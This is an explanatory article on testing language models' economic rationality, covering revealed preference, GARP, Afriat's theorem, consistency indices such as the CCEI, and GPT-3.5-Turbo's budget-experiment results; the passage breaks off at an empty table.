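# Do language models choose rationally? Tests with many goods, prices and risky returns

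## What would it mean for a language model to choose rationally?

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict which words come next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People ask these models to rank alternatives and recommend purchases or investments, and a model that works as an agent can also carry out its recommendation. Whether a model chooses well depends on what its user wants. Economists have an exact definition for a narrower question, whether the choices are consistent with one another. A utility function assigns a number to each option, higher for options the chooser likes better. Economists call a chooser rational if some utility function would produce all of its choices, meaning that the chosen option always has the highest number among those on offer.

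This definition doesn't require any particular tastes. A shopper who buys only tomatoes or only meat can satisfy it. A shopper fails it by buying the tomatoes on a day when the meat is cheaper and the meat on a day when the tomatoes are cheaper, because the first purchase implies a preference for tomatoes over meat and the second implies the opposite.

A consistency test compares a model's answers with one another, and no single question has a right answer. Most other tests of language models mark each answer against a known right one, as with a mathematics problem or a medical case. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, calls consistency testing label-free evaluation, since it needs neither human feedback nor a record of how things turned out. It relies on representation theorems from decision theory, each of which shows that behaviour satisfies certain conditions, or axioms, exactly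 when some well-defined objective would account for it. A model that satisfies the axioms on a given set of answers therefore cannot fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on those answers. The theorems don't show that the objective is a good one, and Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and its utility function were both terrible.

Such a test is informative only if we assume that the chooser is not indifferent between all options. An indifferent chooser could pick any of them, and a utility function that gives every option the same number would fit whatever it did. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without a further assumption, every possible record of purchases passes the test. Economists usually assume that more is better. A weaker assumption is also enough,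 namely that for every bundle (a list of quantities, one for each good on offer), there is another bundle close by that the chooser strictly prefers.

### Preferences and utility

The four axioms concern a preference relation, which ranks options two at a time. A chooser weakly prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B. If it also considers B at least as good as A, it is indifferent between them; otherwise it strictly prefers A. Some options may be lotteries, which yield one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam.

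- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two options. The traveller may rank Bangkok and Amsterdam or call them equally good, but may not decline to compare them.
- Transitivity: rankings carry over. Since Cardiff beats Bangkok and Bangkok beats Amsterdam, Cardiff must beat Amsterdam.
- Continuity: a mixture of better and worse can match anything in between. Some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to the traveller as Bangkok for certain.
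- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam must beat a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, because the Amsterdam half is common to both.

Complete and transitive preferences rank any finite set of options, with ties allowed, and any numbers that preserve the ranking can serve as utilities. These numbers don't measure how much better one option is than another, so averaging them is meaningless. Suppose one coin toss pays prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another pays prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the best prize's utility from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

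Continuity and independence remove this arbitrariness. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the chooser always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery *L* that yields outcome *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, outcome *x*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on, this is

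EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5 instead, Bangkok has 4, which is the same point on another scale, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. An observer can use these three utilities to predict the traveller's preference between any two lotteries over the three cities. The theorem implies that the traveller chooses as if calculating, but not that the traveller actually calculates anything.

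All the axioms have critics who doubt that reason requires them. To take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sensible person probably need not be able to compare teaching two more people to read with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, which conflicts with continuity, yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. If choices violate an axiom, no utility function of the relevant kind fits them, but it takes a further argument to show that the chooser made a mistake.

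### From choices to preferences

Preferences can't be observed directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working from choices alone. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y was affordable, the purchase reveals that x is preferred to y. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, the same shopper must never reveal the opposite preference. Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule to chains of purchases in 1950. A shopper who reveals x preferred to y, and y to z, must not also reveal z preferred to x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat devised a test for any finite list of purchases and proved that every list that passes it fits some well-behaved utility function. Hal Varian restated Afriat's condition in 1982 as the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, and economists have since applied it to language models in this form. Later theorists extended the method to portfolios with uncertain returns,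 where expected utility adds further requirements.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains a person's choices. In revealed preference theory, a preference is the pattern in the choices themselves. This view is convenient for studying language models because an economist can test their choices without first settling whether models make judgements. It also makes completeness trivial, because any forced choice counts as a preference.

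The two views can conflict over a single answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to choose between option A, $20, and option B, $30, or to reply "Indifferent". The model's written reasoning included the statement that an AI has no personal preferences and ended with the conclusion that "Indifferent" was the right response, but its final answer was B. A revealed preference test would record only that final answer.

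### How experimenters obtain a choice

An experimenter gets a choice from a model by writing a prompt that describes the options and asks for one of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. In an opening message, they told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and to give the solutions it liked most. In a second message, they asked it to divide 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with a 50% chance for each. They checked the model's comprehension with three questions, such as what a given split would return, and then posed 25 rounds with different rates of return. Other versions replaced the assets with money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

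Without an assigned role, a model may reply that as an AI it cannot make decisions. Even with one, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes refused to choose, and Chen and colleagues left those cases out of the analysis.

A language model's answers depend on a setting called the sampling temperature. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely piece, so the same prompt gives the same or nearly the same answer. At higher temperatures it sometimes takes less likely pieces. Chen and colleagues used temperature 0 for their main results and also tried 0.5 and 1, where 4.7% and 9.8% of responses, respectively, were unusable. Their findings at those two settings therefore cover only the valid answers.

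They also ran each version 100 times. At a temperature of 1, repeating a prompt shows how much a model's answers vary. Repeating it at a temperature of 0 adds little, because the model gives nearly the same answer each time unless the experimenter changes something in the prompt, such as the prices. At either temperature, 100 runs are a poor substitute for testing 100 people.

It also matters whether the model answers the questions in one session, meaning one continuous conversation, or in several. Within a session, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to, so it could be consistent over 25 rounds by imitating its first few answers. In a new session, it can't see those answers, and any consistency has to come from the model itself or from whatever the prompts have in common.

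Experimenters also decide whether the model answers at once or writes out its reasoning first. Tak and colleagues ran some models both ways, and a test of an axiom may need to treat the two versions as different choosers. The researchers also needed options with a known order to test continuity and independence, so they told the models to maximise monetary gain. That instruction gives the question a correct answer, so a model can pass by doing the arithmetic. A good score then shows that the model can pursue a stated goal consistently, but it is weak evidence that the model had preferences before the prompt gave it a goal.

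### Which answers belong to one agent?

Every axiom assumes that one chooser made all the choices. If Ann prefers tea to coffee and Ben prefers coffee to tea, neither is inconsistent, but their answers would contradict each other if they were recorded as one person's. With human subjects, it is easy to tell who gave which answer. A language model, however, can answer as a fund manager or a small child depending on the prompt, and can do so in thousands of sessions that share no memory. The experimenter therefore has to decide which answers to treat as one chooser's.

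Chen and colleagues treated each run of 25 rounds as one decision maker and scored it separately, so choices in different runs could not contradict each other. Andrews recommends that experimenters fix one role for each batch of questions and test for consistency within it, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Within a role, Andrews also counts violations that arise when the same problem, worded differently, draws different choices. Tak and colleagues similarly pool across layouts. In their test of completeness, they ask each question twice, reversing the order of the options, and count a choice that changes with the order as a failure.

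It is reasonable to expect a model to choose the same way however its options are worded, as long as the options really are the same, because a utility function assigns numbers to options, not to descriptions of them. But it can be hard to tell when two options are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to the philosopher John Broome the view that a context either alters an option, and so belongs in its full description, or makes no difference to its value. By that standard, swapping the labels A and B doesn't alter the options, but giving the model a role can, since a cheque that arrives in a month may be worth less to someone whose rent is due tomorrow.

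Passing a consistency test is also stronger evidence of rationality when the experimenter pools choices across runs. A model could be perfectly consistent within each run of 25 rounds but follow a different utility function in each run, which would be little help to a client who consults it on separate days. At higher temperatures, a model may also give two different answers to the same prompt. The difference could reflect indifference, inconsistency or tastes that vary randomly, and one pair of answers is not enough to determine which.

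### What inconsistency can cost

People who let a model allocate their money can lose some of it if the model chooses inconsistently. The standard illustration is the money pump, a series of trades that each appeal to the chooser but together leave the chooser with the original holdings and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. A dean has three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each higher rank means only slightly less pay. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the gap in pay between them is large.

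The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C. The candidate then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate has A again, is $60 poorer, and still prefers C to A. No utility function is consistent with these trades, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

If a language model choosing among three investment funds had cyclic preferences like the candidate's over the contracts, its client would pay the $60 in fees. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who built money pumps of this kind from language models' intransitive preferences. Even if no one tried to exploit the cycle, the fund the client ended up with would depend on the order in which the model happened to compare them.

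Gustafsson concedes that the simple money pump can fail against a candidate who knows about all three offers beforehand. Such a candidate can reason backwards from the last offer and see that accepting B would lead to the final exchange, and so to having A after paying $60. The candidate would rather have C, so they refuse the second offer and end up $20 poorer but with a contract they prefer to A. Gustafsson goes on to construct more elaborate pumps that work against agents with foresight. The simple pump may be enough against a model that receives each offer in a fresh session, because its prompt includes neither the previous trade nor the next one.

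## How are choices among goods at varying prices tested?

Economists use budget experiments to look for cycles in ordinary purchases. The experimenter names some goods, sets a price for each and asks the chooser to spend a fixed sum on any bundle it can afford. Then the experimenter changes the prices and asks again, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The prices must change enough that each budget set, the set of bundles the chooser can afford, contains some bundles that the others don't. If income rises so much that every bundle in the earlier budget sets costs less than the new sum, a chooser who spends the whole sum always buys a bundle it couldn't afford before, so it can never contradict an earlier purchase.

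The test itself has four steps:

1. Record the prices and the chosen bundle in each round.
2. Work out what each bundle from the other rounds would have cost at this round's prices. If it would have cost no more than the chosen bundle, the chosen bundle is directly revealed preferred to it. If it would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the chooser could have had that bundle and a little more of everything.
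3. Join these direct comparisons into chains. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z.
4. Look for a cycle, meaning a chain that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes at least one strict comparison.

Suppose a chooser has 100 to spend on rice and beans. When rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, it buys 20 units of rice and 40 of beans, written (20, 40). When rice costs 2 and beans cost 1, it buys (40, 20). Each purchase costs 100, but the bundle it passed up would have cost only 80 at the same prices. The first purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (20, 40) over (40, 20), and the second reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amounts of rice and beans can account for both purchases.

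GARP rules out cycles of any length, while the weak axiom (WARP) rules out only cycles of two purchases. Houthakker's rule, the strong axiom (SARP), also covers cycles of any length but is stricter than GARP about ties. Suppose two brands of soup both cost 1 a tin, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys ten tins of one brand on Monday and ten of the other on Tuesday. The shopper could have afforded either purchase on either day, so the purchases violate SARP. They satisfy GARP because both cost the same, and the shopper may not care about the brand. SARP therefore tests for a utility function with a single best bundle in every budget set, whereas GARP allows indifference. A language model that divides the same budget differently on two occasions at the same prices, spending everything each time, does not violate GARP by doing so.

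### Afriat's theorem

Write *p*ₜ for the prices in round *t*, *x*ₜ for the bundle bought in that round, and *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ for what the bundle from round *s* would have cost at round *t*'s prices. Afriat proved that the following statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every round, such that for every pair of rounds *s* and *t*, *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).
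- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function would produce all the purchases.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. The inequalities in the second statement are the Afriat inequalities. One can read *u*ₜ as the utility of the bundle bought in round *t*, and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of money in that round. Each inequality then means that the utility of another bundle can exceed *u*ₜ by at most λₜ times the extra money that bundle would have cost in round *t*.

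For the rice and beans, the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 20λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. If the chooser instead buys (20, 60) at the prices (2, 1), the bundle still costs 100, but it would have cost 140 at (1, 2). The only revealed preference is then for (20, 60) over (20, 40). The inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 40λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 20λ₂, and the values λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, *u*₁ = 0 and *u*₂ = 30 satisfy them.

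Dziewulski and colleagues show how to turn such numbers into a utility function. Every round sets a ceiling on the utility of any bundle *x*, and the function takes the lowest one:

*U*(*x*) = the smallest, over all rounds *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ).

The utility of *r* units of rice and *b* units of beans is the smaller of *r* + 2*b* − 100 and 2*r* + *b* − 70. At the prices (1, 2), the highest utility available for 100 or less is 0, which (20, 40) reaches. At the prices (2, 1), the highest is 30, which (20, 60) reaches. A chooser who maximised this function could therefore have made both purchases.

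A utility maximiser never produces a cycle, because a bundle in a cycle would need more utility than itself. Afriat's theorem also proves the more surprising converse, that if the purchases contain no cycles, solving the inequalities gives a utility function *U* that explains them. No further test of utility maximisation can then reject the same purchases, because a maximiser of *U* could have made them.

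The theorem does not show that the chooser will remain consistent in the next round, or that it is maximising *U* or any other function. In the example, any value of *u*₂ from 20 to 40 would have worked. Purchases of this kind also cannot show whether the chooser's utility function is concave, since any purchases that fit a non-concave function also fit a concave one.

The theorem also assumes that the chooser can buy fractions of a unit. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who can buy only whole units and values two goods equally. With 3 to spend at the prices (3, 2), the shopper buys one unit of the good that costs 3. When the prices are reversed, the shopper buys one unit of the other good, which now costs 3. Each purchase maximises the number of units, because the 1 left over after buying the cheaper good would buy nothing, but together the two purchases violate GARP. Experimenters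 who offer a short list of bundles instead of a continuous budget therefore need an extra assumption. It is enough to assume that the shopper can spend any leftover money on another good that is divisible and that the shopper always wants more of.

### A cycle that no pair of purchases reveals

With three goods, a chooser can violate GARP even though every pair of its purchases is consistent. In the example below, the chooser has 18 to spend in each round and buys bundle a in round 1, b in round 2 and c in round 3. The table shows the cost of each bundle at each round's prices, with the purchases in bold.

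| Round | Prices | a = (4, 1, 4) | b = (4, 4, 1) | c = (1, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | **18** | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 2) | 21 | **18** | 15 |
| 3 | (2, 3, 1) | 15 | 21 | **18** |

In round 1 the chooser picked a when it could afford b but not c, so a is revealed preferred to b. In round 2 it picked b when it could afford c but not a, so b is revealed preferred to c. In round 3 it picked c when it could afford a but not b, so c is revealed preferred to a. These choices satisfy WARP, because no two bundles are each revealed preferred to the other, but they violate GARP, because the three comparisons form a cycle.

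In 1958 Hugh Rose proved that this can't happen with two goods. If there is a cycle, some pair of purchases already conflicts, so checking WARP is enough. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, attribute the difference to the prices. Prices in each round can be scaled so that the chooser's budget is 1. With two goods, any three rounds include one where the price of rice lies between its prices in the other two. Some weighted average of the other two rounds' prices has the same price for rice as this middle round. Only the price of beans can then differ, so the average prices are either no lower than the middle round's for both goods or no higher for both.

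Suppose that round 1 is the middle round, that the average is at least as expensive as round 1's prices, and that the purchases form a cycle in which *x*₁ is revealed preferred to *x*₂, *x*₂ to *x*₃ and *x*₃ to *x*₁. Bundle *x*₃ costs 1 at its own prices and at most 1 at round 2's prices, so it costs at most 1 at the average. It therefore also costs at most 1 at round 1's prices, so the chooser could have afforded *x*₃ when it bought *x*₁. But *x*₃ is also revealed preferred to *x*₁, so the two purchases conflict. A similar argument applies when the average is at most as expensive, and Cherchye and colleagues extend the reasoning to longer cycles.

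With three goods, matching the price of one good leaves two others, and the average price can be higher for one and lower for the other. In the table, the first good costs 1 in round 1 but at least 2 in any average of the prices in rounds 2 and 3, while the third good costs 3 in round 1 but at most 2 in any such average. An experiment with two goods can thus reveal contradictions between pairs of purchases, but it can't separately test whether preferences carry over along a chain.

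### How large is a violation?

GARP gives a yes or no answer, and a single slip in 25 rounds is enough for a no. The usual measure of how far a chooser is from passing is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in the 1970s. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, count *x*ₜ as directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ only if

*p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *e* *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ,

and count the preference as strict if the left side is smaller. At *e* = 1, this is the ordinary test. At *e* = 0.9, a bundle has to be at least 10% cheaper than the chosen one before the comparison counts. Lowering *e* removes comparisons, and eventually no cycle is left. The CCEI is the supremum of the values of *e* for which the purchases satisfy GARP in this relaxed form, meaning the largest such value or the limit they approach. A computer can find it by binary search, testing one value of *e* and then moving up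 or down depending on the result.

In the rice and beans example, both comparisons involve a bundle that would have cost 80 out of 100, so the cycle remains until *e* falls to 0.80, which is the CCEI. In the example with three goods, each comparison involves a bundle that would have cost 15 out of 18, so the CCEI is 15/18, or about 0.83.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what a CCEI score means. If the CCEI is 0.80, there is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function for which the chooser could not have saved materially more than 20% of its spending in any round and still reached the same utility. Under any continuous, strictly increasing utility function, the chooser could have saved almost 20% in at least one round.

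Economists also use two other indices. One is the Houtman-Maks index, the size of the largest set of purchases that don't contradict one another. Houtman and Maks (1985) gave a method for finding such sets in *Determining all maximal data subsets consistent with revealed preference*. The index is one purchase out of two for the rice and beans and two out of three for the three-good cycle. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't depend on how much money is at stake, so a contradiction over a penny counts as much as one over half the budget.

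Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, propose measuring how much a trader could extract from the chooser. When the prices are (1, 2), the trader sells the chooser (20, 40) for 100 and buys (40, 20) on the market for 80. When the prices are (2, 1), the trader sells (40, 20) for 100 and buys (20, 40) for 80. The trader ends up with the same goods as before and a profit of 40. For a cycle of purchases *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, with *x*ₙ₊₁ standing for *x*₁ again, the money pump index is this profit as a share of the chooser's spending:

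MPI = Σ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ.

The money pump index equals 40/200, or 20%, for the rice and beans, and 9/54, or about 17%, for the three-good cycle. Echenique and colleagues applied it to two years of supermarket records from 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP at some point, but the typical index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. Errors in the recorded prices could have produced violations of that size even if every household was maximising a utility function.

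A record with several cycles has several money pump indices, and researchers usually report the mean or the median. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, instead calculate the most a trader could earn from the whole record. Their measure is stricter than GARP. Someone who buys (1, 1) at the prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at the prices (2, 2) satisfies GARP but could have saved money by buying the larger bundle when prices were low. They may have had a good reason to buy more later, such as a holiday meal.

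### Exact ties

The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example in which a chooser buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs 12. At the first prices, (2, 5) would have cost 9, so (4, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to it. At the second prices, (4, 4) would also have cost 12, so (2, 5) is revealed preferred to (4, 4), but not strictly. The two comparisons form a cycle, and because one of them is strict, the choices violate GARP. But any *e* below 1 removes the second comparison and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1.

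The same authors prove that every index has a problem of this kind. If the chooser had bought very slightly less of the first good and more of the second at the prices (2, 1), the tie would have disappeared and GARP would have held. An index must therefore either jump when purchases change very slightly, as the Houtman-Maks index does, or give a perfect score to some purchases that violate GARP, as the CCEI does.

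Andrews's remedy for experiments on language models is to draw prices at random from a continuous range. An exact tie between two rounds then has probability zero, provided that prices are independent across rounds, the model spends its whole budget, and each answer depends only on that round's prices and income. The last condition is easiest to meet if each question is asked in a new session. Without ties, a CCEI of 1 means that GARP holds. Rounding the prices to whole numbers would make ties possible again.

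### Can one compare scores?

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) counted at least 70 empirical studies that use the CCEI and argued that many misread it. Most describe a chooser with a CCEI of 0.80 as wasting 20% of its income. Waste implies that the chooser could have been equally well off while spending less. But if its choices violate GARP, no increasing utility function fits them, so it is unclear what being "equally well off" would mean.

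The claim still fails if we keep the same bundles and ask how cheaply the chooser could have bought them. In an example from Echenique, scaled up to a budget of 100, a shopper buys (40, 80) at the prices (½, 1) and (100, 0) at the prices (1, ½). At the other round's prices, (40, 80) would have cost 80 and (100, 0) would have cost 50. The CCEI is 0.80, as with the rice and beans, yet by swapping the two purchases, the shopper could have bought both bundles for 130 instead of 200, a saving of 35%. The CCEI doesn't reflect the larger of the two savings because lowering *e* to 0.80 removes the comparison with the smaller saving, which is enough to break the cycle.

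| Example | CCEI | Largest consistent set | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and beans | 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 20% |
| Three-good cycle | 0.83 | 2 of 3 | 17% |
| Echenique's shopper | 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 35% |
| Exact tie | 1 | 1 of 2 | 12.5% |

Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the CCEI if it is stated their way, in terms of the savings available for a given utility function. Echenique also recommends their wording. Dziewulski (2020), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, interprets the CCEI psychologically, as a measure of how different two bundles must be before the chooser can tell them apart. These replies give the CCEI a meaning, but they don't show that a higher score always indicates a more rational chooser.

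Echenique's main argument is that a lower CCEI doesn't necessarily mean less stable tastes. In his example, Alice and Bob each have two personalities that take turns shopping. One of Alice's splits its money equally between cheese and bread, and the other splits it equally between knives and rope. One of Bob's spends almost everything on cheese, and the other spends almost everything on knives. At the prices Echenique chose, Alice's CCEI is about 0.42 and Bob's about 0.50, although Bob's two sets of tastes are further apart, measured by the straight-line distance between their budget shares. The example depends on that choice of measure. Alice and Bob both move practically their whole budget between food and hardware, so they are equally unstable if instability is measured by the share of the budget that moves.

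Another of Echenique's examples avoids this problem by giving Alice and Bob the same two personalities. Alice shops with one of them in nine rounds out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.80, because the same conflicting pair of purchases determines the score in both records. A language model that gives one stray answer could therefore score as low as one that alternates between two sets of tastes. The Houtman-Maks index distinguishes the two shoppers, since nine of Alice's ten purchases are consistent with one another but only five of Bob's are. This supports Echenique's advice to report several indices together.

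The CCEI also has no natural threshold for a good score. Hal Varian suggested 0.95, by analogy with statistical significance, but admitted that his reasons were sentimental. The score depends on the budgets as well as the chooser, so a CCEI of 0.95 that is impressive in one experiment may be easy to reach by chance in another.

### How would a random chooser do?

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real choosers with simulated ones that pick at random. In each round, a computer draws a bundle from the budget line, with every point equally likely. It simulates thousands of choosers this way, and the share that violate GARP estimates the test's power.

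The two budgets in the rice and beans example are a very weak test by this standard. A random chooser violates GARP only if it buys less than 33⅓ units of rice at the prices (1, 2) and more than 33⅓ at the prices (2, 1). Each happens one time in three, so only one random chooser in nine fails. With 25 budgets, 300 pairs of rounds could produce a contradiction, and a random chooser is much more likely to fail. Adding goods without adding rounds can weaken the test.

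Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids*, used this benchmark in an experiment with 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 undergraduates. The participants chose among bundles of potato chips and fruit juice from 11 lists, each along a budget line, and received their choice from one list picked at the end. The researchers simulated 10,000 random choosers who were equally likely to pick any bundle on a list, and another 10,000 who picked each bundle as often as the participants had. The second group is a harder benchmark to beat if most people choose similar bundles.

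| Choosers | Average number of choices in violation, out of 11 | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Random, equal probabilities | 8.9 | 0.65 |
| Random, participants' frequencies | 8.3 | 0.75 |

Only 2% of random choosers who picked each option as often as the participants did had no violations, compared with 26% of the second graders and 65% of the undergraduates. The children's choices were far from random. But Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a participant who passed their test might fail a more demanding one.

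The first adult comparison group consisted of economics graduate students and faculty. Most spent everything on one good and later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they wanted, so their near-perfect consistency revealed little about their tastes.

Choosing at random is also only one way to be inconsistent. Echenique shows that two experiments can be equally good at detecting random choosers but differ in how well they detect someone with unstable tastes. Suppose a shopper spends 98% of the budget on the second of three goods in one round and 98% on the third good in the next. If the prices are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1), the shopper's CCEI is about 0.2. If they are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (0.1, 1, 1), there is no violation. Random choosers would fail equally often in both cases, because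 the two pairs of budgets differ only in how the goods are labelled. An experimenter who suspects that a model switches between two sets of tastes should therefore simulate a chooser that does so and check that the test detects it at the planned prices.

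## How consistent were models when dividing a budget between two goods?

GPT-3.5-Turbo chose more consistently than people in the first budget experiment on a language model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2023. The model completed 100 runs of 25 rounds for each of the four pairs of goods, making 10,000 choices. The tables below label the pairs risk (the two assets), time (money now or later), social (money for oneself or a stranger) and food.

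The prompts stated prices as returns. For example, each point invested in asset A might return $0.80 and each point in asset B $0.20, so the price of a dollar would be 1.25 points from asset A and 5 points from asset B. The researchers drew both returns at random from between 0.1 and 1 and required at least one to be 0.5 or more.

They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample, 115 of whom saw the same wording as the model. The others saw one of two variations described below.

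| Version | Model: mean CCEI | Model: runs with no violation | People: mean CCEI | People with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 95% | 0.980 | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 89% | 0.985 | 79% |
| Social | 0.997 | 81% | 0.967 | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 92% | 0.963 | 43% |

Random choice can't explain these scores. Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on the same kind of budgets, and 99.9% of them violated GARP, with an average CCEI of about 0.72. The model was also more consistent than people on the Houtman-Maks index and the money pump index, so its lead does not depend on using the CCEI. Earlier studies of people had found average CCEIs between 0.81 and 0.99.

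The human participants had little reason to be careful, however. They received $6 for taking part, and only one in 30 received a bonus. For the food choices, the bonus was $50 regardless of what they chose. Half of them finished the instructions and all 100 decisions in about 30 minutes, which is less than 20 seconds per decision. Some of the gap between the model and the participants may therefore be due to the participants rushing.

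### One rule for four pairs of goods

A chooser can satisfy GARP while ignoring prices, for example by spending everything on the first good in every round. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if relative quantities always move in the opposite direction to relative prices and 0 if the two are unrelated. The model's average correlation was between −0.95 and −0.99 in the four versions, compared with between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

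A model could pass this check with a simple habit that doesn't depend on prices, such as always spending 50 points on each good. Fifty points buy less of a good when its price is higher, so the correlation would be exactly −1 and the CCEI would be 1, which are both perfect scores.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did more than split its points evenly. The researchers estimated its tastes by fitting a utility function that ranks bundles by

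α*x*₁^ρ + (1 − α)*x*₂^ρ,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the quantities of the two goods. The number α is the weight on the first good. In the risk version it is the weight on whichever asset would pay more. The number ρ measures how readily the chooser moves spending towards the cheaper good. If ρ is close to 0, the chooser spends fixed shares of the budget on the two goods, and if ρ is 1 and the weights are equal, it spends everything on the cheaper one.

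The model's estimates were almost the same in all four versions. Its α was between 0.50 and 0.51, and its ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52. People's estimates varied much more, from 0.51 to 0.74 for α and from 0.33 to 0.98 for ρ.

When both numbers are exactly ½, the chooser maximises √*x*₁ + √*x*₂. Write *M* and *N* for the two returns and *a* for the points spent on the first good. The chooser then maximises √(*Ma*) + √(*N*(100 − *a*)), and setting the derivative to zero gives

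*a* / (100 − *a*) = *M* / *N*.

It divides its points in proportion to the returns, so at returns of 0.8 and 0.2 it puts 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. At the same returns, the estimated functions for GPT-3.5-Turbo give the first good between 78 and 83 points for every pair of goods.

This rule uses only the two numbers in the prompt, whether they refer to meat, tomatoes or a stranger's income. If a point is worth $0.20 to oneself and $0.80 to a stranger, the estimates imply that the model keeps about 20 points, while people keep about 70. GARP can't show whether the model weighed its own income equally with a stranger's or applied the same arithmetic to every question, because both would produce the same choices.

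The runs followed similar tastes, which scoring them separately could not show, since each run could be consistent but have different tastes from the others. Chen and colleagues built artificial choosers by drawing 25 choices at random from the records of all the runs. Only 8% to 26% of these mixtures violated GARP, depending on the version, compared with at least 95% when the researchers mixed different people's choices in the same way. Such similarity is unsurprising at temperature 0, but it means that a user would have found much the same tastes on different days, as long as the wording stayed the same.

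### The same budgets in different words

The model was much less consistent when Chen and colleagues changed the wording. In one variation they inverted the prices, so instead of saying that one point in asset A returned $0.80, the prompt said that 1.25 points returned $1. Apart from rounding, this leaves the budget set unchanged. In another variation the model chose from 11 bundles spaced evenly along the budget line. The prompt listed them as payoffs, such as ($72, $2), and no longer mentioned points or returns.

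The table shows the model's mean CCEI, with the share of runs that scored below 0.9 in brackets.

| Version | Original wording | Prices turned around | List of 11 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
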